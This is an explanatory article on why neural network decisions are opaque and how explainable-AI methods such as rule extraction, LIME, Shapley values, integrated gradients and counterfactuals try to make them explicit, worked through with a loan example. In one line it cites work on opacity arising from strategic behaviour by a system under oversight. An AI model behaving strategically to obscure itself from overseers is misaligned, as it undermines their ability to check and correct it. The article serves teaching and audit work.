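# Making neural network decisions explicit, and justifying the choice of an opaque model

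## What does it mean that a neural network's decisions are not explicit?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into an output through many simple sums, using numbers set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Some lenders use neural networks to estimate credit risk, hospitals use them to read scans, and the language models behind chatbots are very large neural networks. Neural networks often predict well, but they contain no written statement of the rule they apply, which is a problem for anyone who has to check or contest a decision. The field of explainable AI develops methods for recovering such a statement, or at least approximating it. A separate, partly legal debate concerns what a network's supplier owes other people when it cannot give them such a statement.

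### One loan application, two models

Most regulated consumer lending still uses scorecards, which assign points to facts about an applicant and add them up. Logistic regression, the statistical method behind most scorecards, became the industry default by the 1990s and, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), has remained so. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) built a scorecard from public data on 150,000 borrowers. It uses five facts to estimate the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

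An imaginary applicant is 45, uses 60% of their available card credit, has nine open credit lines and loans, has one property loan and has paid late before. The scorecard gives 6 points for card use, 1 for the number of credit lines, minus 1 for the property loan and 9 for the late payment. The total is 15, which corresponds to a risk of 26.8%. A lender with a 10% risk limit would flag the application.

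The card also lets a reader work out how the result would change if the applicant's details were different. Without the late payment, the total would be 6 and the risk 2.8%. Turning 52 would take off 2 points, but the risk would be 14% and the lender would still flag the application. Paying the card balances down to zero would bring the total to 9 and the risk to 2.8%. A critic can see that a property loan counts in the applicant's favour, and can ask why.

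Now suppose that a small neural network judges the same person. The weights in this table are invented, for illustration only.

| Input | Applicant | Scorecard points | Weight into unit A | Weight into unit B | Weight into unit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (divided by 100) | 0.45 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of card credit in use | 0.6 | 6 | 0.9 | −1.5 | 0.7 |
| Open credit lines (divided by 10) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
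| Property loan | 1 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Earlier late payment | 1 | 9 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Starting value | | | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Result | | 15 points | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0 |

Each unit multiplies every input by a number, its *weight*, and adds the products to a starting value. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on; if the total is negative, as it is for unit C here, the unit passes on zero. The number that a unit passes on in a particular case is its *activation*. A last step combines the three activations:

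2.0 × A − 1.6 × B + 1.3 × C − 1.4 = −0.96

A standard curve, the logistic function, converts −0.96 into a probability of 27.7%.

The two models almost agree about this applicant, but the network's table is much harder to use. Having more credit lines raises unit A, which increases the estimated risk, and also raises unit B, which reduces it. For this applicant, a tenth credit line would lower the estimate slightly, from 27.7% to 27.4%. For an otherwise identical person who uses 90% of their card credit, unit B drops to zero and a tenth line raises the estimate from 51.5% to 53.5%. The effect of another credit line can't be read from any single weight and has to be calculated for each person.

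A patient reader can still do this with 22 numbers, so a network of this size is not really opaque. But the formula that applies to a case depends on which units are at zero, and the number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of units. Three units allow at most eight patterns, while a single layer of 100 units, fed by five inputs that vary freely, allows up to about 79 million. Working networks usually have many layers, and large language models have billions of weights.

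### Why publishing the weights does not settle the matter

*Training* is the procedure that sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, runs past applications through the network and compares the outputs with what the borrowers went on to do. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but typically not the final values. A weight of −1.5 on card use is the value at which the adjustments stopped, and no document gives a reason for it.

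Developers normally have all the weights already, but Zednik notes that they are often the first to ask for explanations. He gives two reasons why the weights alone do not help much. The effect of one weight depends on many others, as with the credit lines above, and deep networks form internal representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights. The second problem is worse when a network packs several such representations into the same units (superposition). *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) makes a similar point from the injured party's perspective: experts who have the source code, the trained parameters and all the datasets may still find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision.

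The training process is also hard to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the finished prediction function from "learning opacity", the difficulty of understanding how training produced it. A full training log would therefore not provide the explanation missing from the weights.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) describes Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants. The model was trained on ten years of CVs and learned to mark down applications that referred to women's colleges or sports. This bias arose from many weak signals in combination, so it was not explicit in any one rule that an auditor could find and delete.

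An *opaque model* is one that a competent person cannot follow from input to output, even with full access to it. An *interpretable model* is one whose own structure a person can read and check. The difference is a matter of degree, and opacity is not limited to neural networks. Rystrøm and colleagues count random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, among the opaque systems. They also observe that a linear regression with thousands of variables can be too large for a person to take in, even though every coefficient is visible.

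### Secrecy, lack of expertise, and mismatch

People call a system opaque for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The standard classification comes from the researcher Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 distinguished three sources of opacity. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, restate them for medicine:

- **Secrecy.** A company or government conceals key elements of the system.
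- **Lack of expertise.** The user does not have the technical knowledge to understand the system, though a specialist might.
- **Mismatch of scale and form.** The model is the product of mathematical optimisation over a great many dimensions at once, and human reasoning does not work that way.

Technical methods help with some of these more than others. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that built-in explanation facilities can address both lack of expertise and mismatch, but that secrecy can be hard to solve and solving it may not always be desirable. That seems right about secrecy, which ends when an owner discloses information or is compelled to. The claim about expertise is also fairly safe, since a plain-language summary of a scorecard is easy to produce. Mismatch is harder because a method has to compress millions of interacting numbers into something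 a person can hold in mind, and it will leave things out. Testing is needed to find out whether those omissions matter.

These sources of opacity can also combine. A public agency that uses a commercial language model faces mismatch inside the model, secrecy around its training data and, often, a shortage of staff who could evaluate either. Burrell's list may not be complete, since *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds, among other things, opacity that comes from strategic behaviour by the system under oversight. The list is still useful for assessing a supplier's claims, because only mismatch supports the claim that "we cannot explain the model", which is different from "we will not show you the model".

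### Explanations, faithful and otherwise

Someone who wants an account of a decision can use an interpretable model from the start, or train an opaque model and then apply a separate method to produce a *post hoc explanation*. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against the post hoc route in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are.

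Explanations also differ in whether they cover one decision or the whole model. For a scorecard, the same table explains both. In the small network above, another credit line would lower the estimate for the 45-year-old applicant but not for the neighbour who uses 90% of their card credit. A collection of accurate explanations of single decisions is therefore not an explanation of the whole model, and an average over all applicants can be wrong about any one of them.

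The most important property in either case is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model really computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation of the loan network's decision can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the network rated them a high risk partly because they have too many open credit lines. Any loan officer would accept that, and the scorecard does add a point for it. But it is false as a description of how the network treated this applicant, because closing one account would raise the estimate from 27.7% to 28.0%.

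Rudin gives a higher-stakes example, COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not. A copy can therefore have high *fidelity*, meaning that its outputs usually match the original's, but low faithfulness. Rudin says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and outsiders cannot check because the tool is secret.

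Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it. An explanation can look right without being faithful, so asking people whether it looks right does not test its faithfulness. If they could tell whether it was faithful, they would already understand the model. An explanation that helps people perform better is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

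A proper test is one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work in which some methods produced the same explanation after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, which means the explanation could not be about the model. Interpretable designs need checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified, and cite attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns a weight to each word. Researchers read those weights as a record of what the model relied on until later work cast doubt on that reading.

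Even sound tests of an explanation's faithfulness can give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A *sufficiency* test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model's score for its output stays high. A *comprehensiveness* test removes those inputs and checks whether the score falls. Suppose a model flags anyone with a late payment or a card at its limit, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the late payment passes the sufficiency test, because the late payment alone triggers the flag, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the flag remains without it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test needs its own justification, based on what the explanation is for.

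Rudin agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that post hoc explanations lose information, but would stop using them for high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will probably never find a perfectly faithful explanation, and want them to establish when one is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs. Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is more workable, provided that someone measures it.

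*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model is wrong about the world. For example, a faithful explanation of a bad lending model accurately describes how it makes bad lending decisions. Hatherley and colleagues make a related distinction between explaining a judgement, which means saying how the reasoner reached it, and justifying it, which means saying why it is a good judgement.

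### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Opacity is relative to a person, because different people need to know different things about a system. Zednik illustrates this with a system that assesses loan risk. A developer who has to correct the system needs to know which internal variables carry an input through to the output, because those are the variables to change. An auditor may need to find out whether the system has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk, which usually means examining many decisions. The bank employee who decides on the application has to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The applicant needs to know which facts about them counted. On Zednik's account, how the software stores those facts neither concerns the applicant nor belongs to them.

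An explanation made for one of these people can be useless to another. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of an explanation that suits manufacturers and auditors but conveys almost nothing to a doctor without a background in computer science. The claim that a system is explainable is therefore incomplete without a stated audience and purpose.

The EU's AI Act groups these people differently, by their role in supplying and using the system. In the definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds a credit model and runs it under its own name is both. A bank that licenses one from a software company is only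 a deployer, but a rejected applicant will still ask the bank for reasons.

That split matters most for models that organisations buy from outside. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that agencies have typically trained narrower opaque models in-house, keeping control of the data and the development. With general-purpose models, such as large language models, an outside company often does the training, and the deployer can no longer fully inspect or control the result. The deployer can test the model on its own cases, but it depends on the provider to explain how the model works inside, or why no such explanation exists.

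## Can a trained network be rewritten as rules?

One way to make a network's decisions explicit is *rule extraction*, which converts the trained network into if-then rules or a decision tree that a person can check. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on rule extraction and dates the first method to 1988. Many more methods followed in the 1990s, after which the field declined before picking up again in recent years. Most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers.

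Two main kinds of method extract rules from a trained network. *Decompositional* methods derive a rule for each unit from its weights and then combine the rules. *Pedagogical* methods run the network on many inputs and fit rules or a decision tree to the outputs. The result is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model trained to imitate an opaque one.

Some early work was on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state forward. In the early 1990s, researchers grouped similar internal states and recorded which symbol led from one group to another. This gave them a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that a person can follow by hand.

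### Two routes to one rule

Suppose a network decides on loans from three yes/no inputs, A (missed payment), B (high debt) and C (stable job), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has two hidden units, which output 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise:

- h1 fires if A + B is at least 2.
- h2 fires if C is 1.
- The output is "refuse" if h1 − h2 is at least 1.

The decompositional method starts by interpreting each unit. A + B reaches 2 only if both inputs are 1, so h1 stands for "A and B", while h2 stands for "C". The difference h1 − h2 reaches 1 only if h1 fires and h2 does not. Substituting the meanings of h1 and h2 gives the rule **refuse if A and B and not C**.

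The pedagogical approach runs all eight possible applicants through the network without examining its units. The network refuses only the applicant with a missed payment, high debt and no stable job, so the rule is the same.

Reading rules from units works here because the units are simple switches. Most networks have units that output graded numbers, so a method has to approximate those numbers or treat many ranges separately. Querying requires only the ability to run the network, but 30 yes/no inputs already allow more than a billion combinations, so in practice the method uses a sample of them.

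Querying also cannot distinguish two networks that give the same outputs. A network with a single unit that fires if A + B − C is at least 2 refuses exactly the same applicants as the original network. The extracted rule correctly describes both networks' decisions but omits h1 and h2, which a developer would need to know about to correct the original network.

### TREPAN, step by step

The classic example of the oracle route is TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It builds a decision tree as follows:

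1. **Relabel the data.** TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and uses the network's outputs as labels. The tree starts as a single node.
2. **Choose a node to split.** It picks the node with the highest value of *reach × (1 − fidelity)*, where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree matches the network. A node with 40% of cases and 80% agreement scores 0.08, ahead of a node with 10% of cases and 50% agreement, which scores 0.05.
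3. **Generate more cases.** Ordinary tree-building runs short of data near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN invents extra cases that satisfy every test on the path to the node, drawing each input's value from its distribution in the training data, and the network labels them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before each split.
4. **Choose a test.** It finds the best single test and then tries to extend it to an *m-of-n* test, which a case passes if at least m of n conditions hold. The loan rule above is the test "3 of {A, B, not C}".
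5. **Stop.** A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases there get the same output. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, here 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik tested it on networks with at most one hidden layer and 40 hidden units.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
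| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

These are good results for trees that fit on a page. The trees are this small partly because Craven and Shavlik limited their size. They added the limit because some networks need very large trees for a close match.

### What a fidelity score leaves out

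Fidelity is the share of tested cases in which the surrogate and the network give the same output. At 95% fidelity, an explanation based on the surrogate is wrong in one case in twenty, or 500 out of 10,000 loan applications.

The 500 cases where the rules and the network disagree may not be a random selection. Suppose the network refuses 500 of the 10,000 applicants. The rule "approve everyone" then has 95% fidelity but gets every refusal wrong, and refusals are the only decisions anyone is likely to contest. A single fidelity figure is therefore weak evidence unless the provider also breaks it down by outcome and type of applicant.

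Similar accuracy is even weaker evidence of fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts logic rules from networks with one hidden layer and infers high fidelity from similar accuracy. Its best network was 96.3% accurate and the rules 94%. The two could disagree on anywhere from 2.3% to 9.7% of cases, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Rules can even outperform a network while explaining it poorly. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate rule sets, keeping those that best match a network's outputs. In one test, they trained a network on the middle 80% of a breast cancer dataset and held back the cases with extreme values. On ordinary test cases, the network was 100% accurate and the rules 94.7%, which implies a fidelity of about 94.7%. On the extreme cases, the network's accuracy fell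 to 75.9%, while the rules reached 90.9%. The paper reasonably presents this as a strength, since the rules seem to generalise better, but it also means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 15% of the extreme cases. The rules therefore reveal little about why the network misjudged some of these patients, since they judged most of the same patients correctly.

The same problem arises when researchers prune rules. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie fitted a surrogate tree to each of two clinical networks and converted the trees into 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes. They then reduced these to four and eight rules. The smaller sets were 92% and 73% accurate, compared with 94% and 77% for the networks. They chose the rules partly by removing some and checking whether accuracy rose. But a rule that lowers accuracy may correctly describe a mistake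 the network makes, and an auditor would want to keep it. Alsowail and colleagues explain that the translation they call "exact" is the step from tree to rules. The tree itself only approximates the network.

### Why exact rules become unreadable

An exact conversion would avoid these problems. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network of ReLU units, the kind used in the previous section's five-input loan network, can be converted into a decision tree with identical outputs. Each path through the tree corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive units, and each leaf holds a linear formula. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for building such a tree.

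For the 45-year-old applicant in that example, the first two units were active and the third was at zero. Substituting their weights into the last step gives the exact formula for this applicant's leaf, with the inputs scaled as before:

score = −3.12 − 3.68 × age + 4.20 × card use − 0.16 × credit lines − 2.20 × property loan + 3.64 × late payment

The result is −0.96, as it should be, and the formula reads much like a scorecard. It also shows why credit lines have an odd effect. Their weight is slightly negative in this leaf but +0.80 in the leaf that applies to the neighbour who uses 90% of their card credit.

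The trouble is the number of leaves and the conditions for reaching them. This formula holds only while the second unit stays active, which requires that

0.8 × age − 1.5 × card use + 0.6 × credit lines + 0.5 × property loan − 0.9 × late payment + 0.7 > 0

and the other two units add a condition each. As for the number of leaves, Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, describe a related type of network in which M units can stand for a tree with 2^M leaves, so 30 units could require more than a billion. A network stays compact because it uses the same units in many different combinations, whereas a tree has to write out each combination separately.

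The number of rules also depends on the rule language. A single unit can implement "refuse if at least 10 of 20 warning signs are present", and one m-of-n rule expresses it. Written with only "and" and "or", the same policy needs 184,756 rules, one for each way of choosing ten signs from twenty. Craven and Shavlik used m-of-n tests partly because they had found that methods limited to plain "and" rules usually produced rule sets far too complex to understand. A richer language helps in cases like this, but nobody has a general shorthand for the ways a deep network combines its units.

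Checking a short list of rules against the network is also hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether given rules hold for a ReLU network on every input is *co-NP-complete*. One counterexample refutes a rule, but confirming it requires excluding every counterexample, and no known algorithm does that for all such networks in time polynomial in their size. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular small network may still be easy to check. To Wurm's knowledge, nobody had studied the problem in some 30 years of work on rule extraction.

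Some recent designs get exact rules by restricting the network before training. In *TT-Sparse* (2026), each unit reads only k yes/no inputs, so a program can list all 2^k cases (32 if k is 5) and shorten the list to a formula. The shortening step may ignore input patterns that never occurred in the training data, and the formula is then exact only for patterns that did occur. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks that are equivalent to a logical formula if every unit meets a specified condition. Neither design helps a provider that already has a network with ordinary units.

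It is also unclear how short a rule set has to be. Researchers mostly count rules or conditions and assume that fewer is better. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations, 79 of them on extraction, and found that few of the 273 involved human subjects.

### Rules from image and language networks

Images add a difficulty, because a rule about single pixels means nothing to a reader. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one solution, NeSyFOLD, which uses the filters in a network's last convolutional layer. Each filter detects some visual pattern, and NeSyFOLD converts the filters' activity to yes or no values, then learns rules from them. To give the filters names such as "bed", someone first has to label the objects in the images.

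Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues used no such labels in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025). They trained one network to predict an image's class from small patches, and a second network on those predictions and the whole image. They then extracted rules from the second network. The results come from a single run on each dataset.

| Images | Rules | Training images per rule (average) | Reported fidelity | Test images no rule covers |
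|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,825 | 473 | 99.05% | 2.13% |
| Happy or not happy faces (FER2013) | 7,277 | 23 | 91.49% | 16.01% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 22,233 | 6 | 76.55% | 24.42% |

The fidelity figures overstate the match between the rules and the network, because an image that no rule covers counts as agreement. The CIFAR-10 rules match the network on about 69% of the images they cover. *Bern2Edge* (2026) also reports incomplete coverage on census data, where compact rule sets covered 77.6% to 89.5% of test cases and wider coverage took more rules.

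A typical rule has only three or four conditions, but many conditions refer to the first network's guesses, for example that a certain patch has at least a given probability of belonging to a zero. One rule for trucks includes a patch's probability of belonging to a frog, probably because of the patch's colours. The rules show how the second network uses these guesses but don't explain the guesses themselves.

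*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt for language models. They converted two complete networks, DistilGPT2 and BERT, into circuits of yes/no statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Both networks are very small compared with current language models, and here they only had to sort tweets into four emotions. The method replaces one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, and lets the remaining blocks adapt to the new logic before it replaces the next.

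The best circuits gave the same answer as the original networks on 69.5% of test tweets for DistilGPT2 and 71.1% for BERT. A simple model that only adds up weights for individual word pieces agreed with each network on about 65%. Li and colleagues report that an exported hardware description reproduces the circuit "bit for bit", but this compares two versions of the circuit, not the circuit with the original network.

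A reader can trace a circuit's decision. For a tweet about being exhausted enough to cry, 73 statements hold in the last block, and the strongest votes for "sadness" lead back to a crying emoji and from there to the words "cry" and "exhausted". This explains the circuit's answer, but 70% fidelity is too low to rely on the circuit as an explanation of a network that stays in use. Li and colleagues intend the circuit to replace the network, and for that purpose its fidelity matters less than its accuracy, which is about eight percentage points below the network's.

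### A "scientific theory" of a black box

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) make a more modest proposal, that whoever maintains a network should also maintain a rule-based record that matches every output observed so far. The idea comes from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a good scientific theory has to agree with all the observations but need not be true about what nobody can observe. The record is a theory in this sense, so it isn't meant to describe how the network actually produces its outputs.

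It has five parts: a store of observations, a specified type of readable model, procedures for building and updating that model, the current model itself, and documentation that would let an outsider audit and maintain all of it. When a new observation contradicts the model, the update procedure has to restore agreement.

Müller and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm called CoBoT and a network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three age classes from seven measurements. For each animal, CoBoT records the measurements, the network's output and up to three inputs that mattered most according to LIME, a method that fits a small surrogate around a single case. Its rules are boxes, meaning ranges of values for those inputs, each with a class attached. A new case can require three kinds of repair:

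- If LIME picks a combination of inputs that has not come up before, CoBoT creates a new box.
- If the case falls outside the existing boxes for its combination, CoBoT stretches a box of the right class or, failing that, adds one.
- If the case falls in a box of the wrong class, CoBoT dissolves the box and redistributes its contents.

If two cases have the same values for the chosen inputs but different outputs, CoBoT allows one more input per rule and rebuilds everything from the stored observations.

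After 4,177 observations and 187 updates, the record had 20 boxes across 16 combinations of inputs. An auditor can trace each box to the cases behind it, and a user can look up the nearest box of another class to see which measurements would have to change.

Twenty boxes is a short description of a network with four hidden layers, but to find the box for a new animal, CoBoT first has to run the network and then LIME. At least 12 of the 16 combinations contain a single box and therefore a single class. This suggests that LIME, which runs when the network's output is already known, does much of the separating of animals into classes. If LIME picks the wrong inputs, the rule will cite them while still matching the network's output.

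The theory is also guaranteed to agree with the network only on recorded cases, so any new case may force an update. A dated record of every contradiction and repair would still give an auditor more information than a fidelity score measured once before release. The record applies to one fixed version of the network, so after retraining the provider has to build a new theory, though it can reuse the stored inputs.

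## Can a single decision be explained by scoring its inputs?

A set of rules that covers a whole network is often too long to read, but a rejected loan applicant needs only one decision explained. *Attribution* methods aim to do this by scoring each input's contribution to the output. The best known are LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change that would have led to a different decision.

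Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default for an applicant who has missed payments and has high debt.

| Inputs known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Missed payments only | 0.30 |
| Debt only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The two inputs together raise the risk by 0.50. Separately, they raise it by 0.20 and 0.10, so the remaining 0.20 comes from their combination. An attribution method still has to divide that 0.20 between the two inputs.

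### LIME

The small surrogate that LIME fits around a single case is usually a linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. **Split the case into readable parts.** In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. **Make variants.** LIME switches random parts off, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
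3. **Run the opaque model** on every variant.
4. **Weight the variants.** A variant z counts for more if it is close to the original case x. Its weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. **Fit a linear model.** LIME looks for a linear model g, using at most K parts, that makes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible, where f is the opaque model. The coefficients of g are the scores.

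The loan example has only four variants. If σ is very large, all four count equally, and the scores are 0.30 for missed payments and 0.20 for debt. If σ is very small, the variant with both inputs switched off hardly counts, and the scores approach 0.40 and 0.30. These add up to 0.70, although the risk rose by only 0.50. The user has to choose σ, and the model does not determine which value is right. LIME also draws its variants at random, so a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

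LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect this.

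Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. A linear model may also fit badly even near the case being explained, though LIME can measure and report how poor the fit is.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. In an explanation the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the change in the model's output. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders:

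- **Missed payments first.** The risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30, so missed payments get 0.20. Debt then raises it to 0.60 and gets 0.30.
- **Debt first.** The risk rises from 0.10 to 0.20, so debt gets 0.10. Missed payments then raise it to 0.60 and get 0.40.

The average is 0.30 for missed payments and 0.20 for debt, which add up to the rise of 0.50. For M inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

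The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among methods that add up one score per input, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores account for the whole output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to make that input contribute more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting and does not limit the number of inputs. This shortcut is useful because the full formula requires predictions for all 2^M combinations of M inputs.

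### How the baseline changes the scores

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so "not known" has to mean something else. In practice, SHAP fills the gap with values from a comparison group and averages the results. Suppose the four risks above came from filling in "no missed payments" and "low debt". Other comparison groups give the same applicant different scores:

| Comparison group | Starting risk | Missed payments | Debt |
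|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, low debt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Missed payments, low debt | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Half of each | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in every row, but the main reason changes from missed payments to debt. All three rows are correct, because each explains why the applicant is a higher risk than a different group of people. A list of scores is therefore incomplete without the comparison group.

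Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Lundberg and Lee define a missing input by what is typical given the known ones, but the usual calculation treats the inputs as independent, which can produce combinations that real applicants almost never have. Their definition avoids such combinations but can credit an input that the model ignores. If high debt and missed payments always occur together, and the model uses only missed payments, debt still gets half the credit.

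### Integrated gradients

A *gradient* measures how fast the output changes as one input changes. It is easy to calculate for a neural network but can be misleading as a score of the input's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire rise.

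Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline case x′, moves in a straight line to the actual case x and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the method remains the most widely used of its family.

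The five-input loan network from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. Take as the baseline the same 45-year-old applicant with no card credit in use and no earlier late payment. Between the baseline and the real applicant, the network's score (before its conversion to a probability) rises from −4.76 to −0.96, or by 3.80. Unit B is active along the whole line, while unit A only becomes active 72% of the way along. The gradient for card use is 2.40 before that point and 4.20 after it, and for the late payment it is 1.44 and then 3.64. The scores are:

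- card use: 0.6 × (0.72 × 2.40 + 0.28 × 4.20) = 1.74
- late payment: 1 × (0.72 × 1.44 + 0.28 × 3.64) = 2.06

Shapley values with the same baseline give 1.90 to each input, because either change alone raises the score by 1.44. Both methods account for the full increase of 3.80, but only integrated gradients ranks the late payment first. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar conflict between the two methods and concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

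For a large network, a program approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up. The user must again choose a baseline. They suggest a black image for object recognition, but the formula then gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the network relies on it.

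They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected versions. The mathematics is now sounder, but a uniqueness proof justifies the method only to someone who accepts its requirements.

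### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about scores than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation tells them, for example, "with two fewer missed payments you would have been accepted". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to everyone subject to an automated decision. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change to the person's data that would have changed the decision.

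To find one, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for new inputs x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

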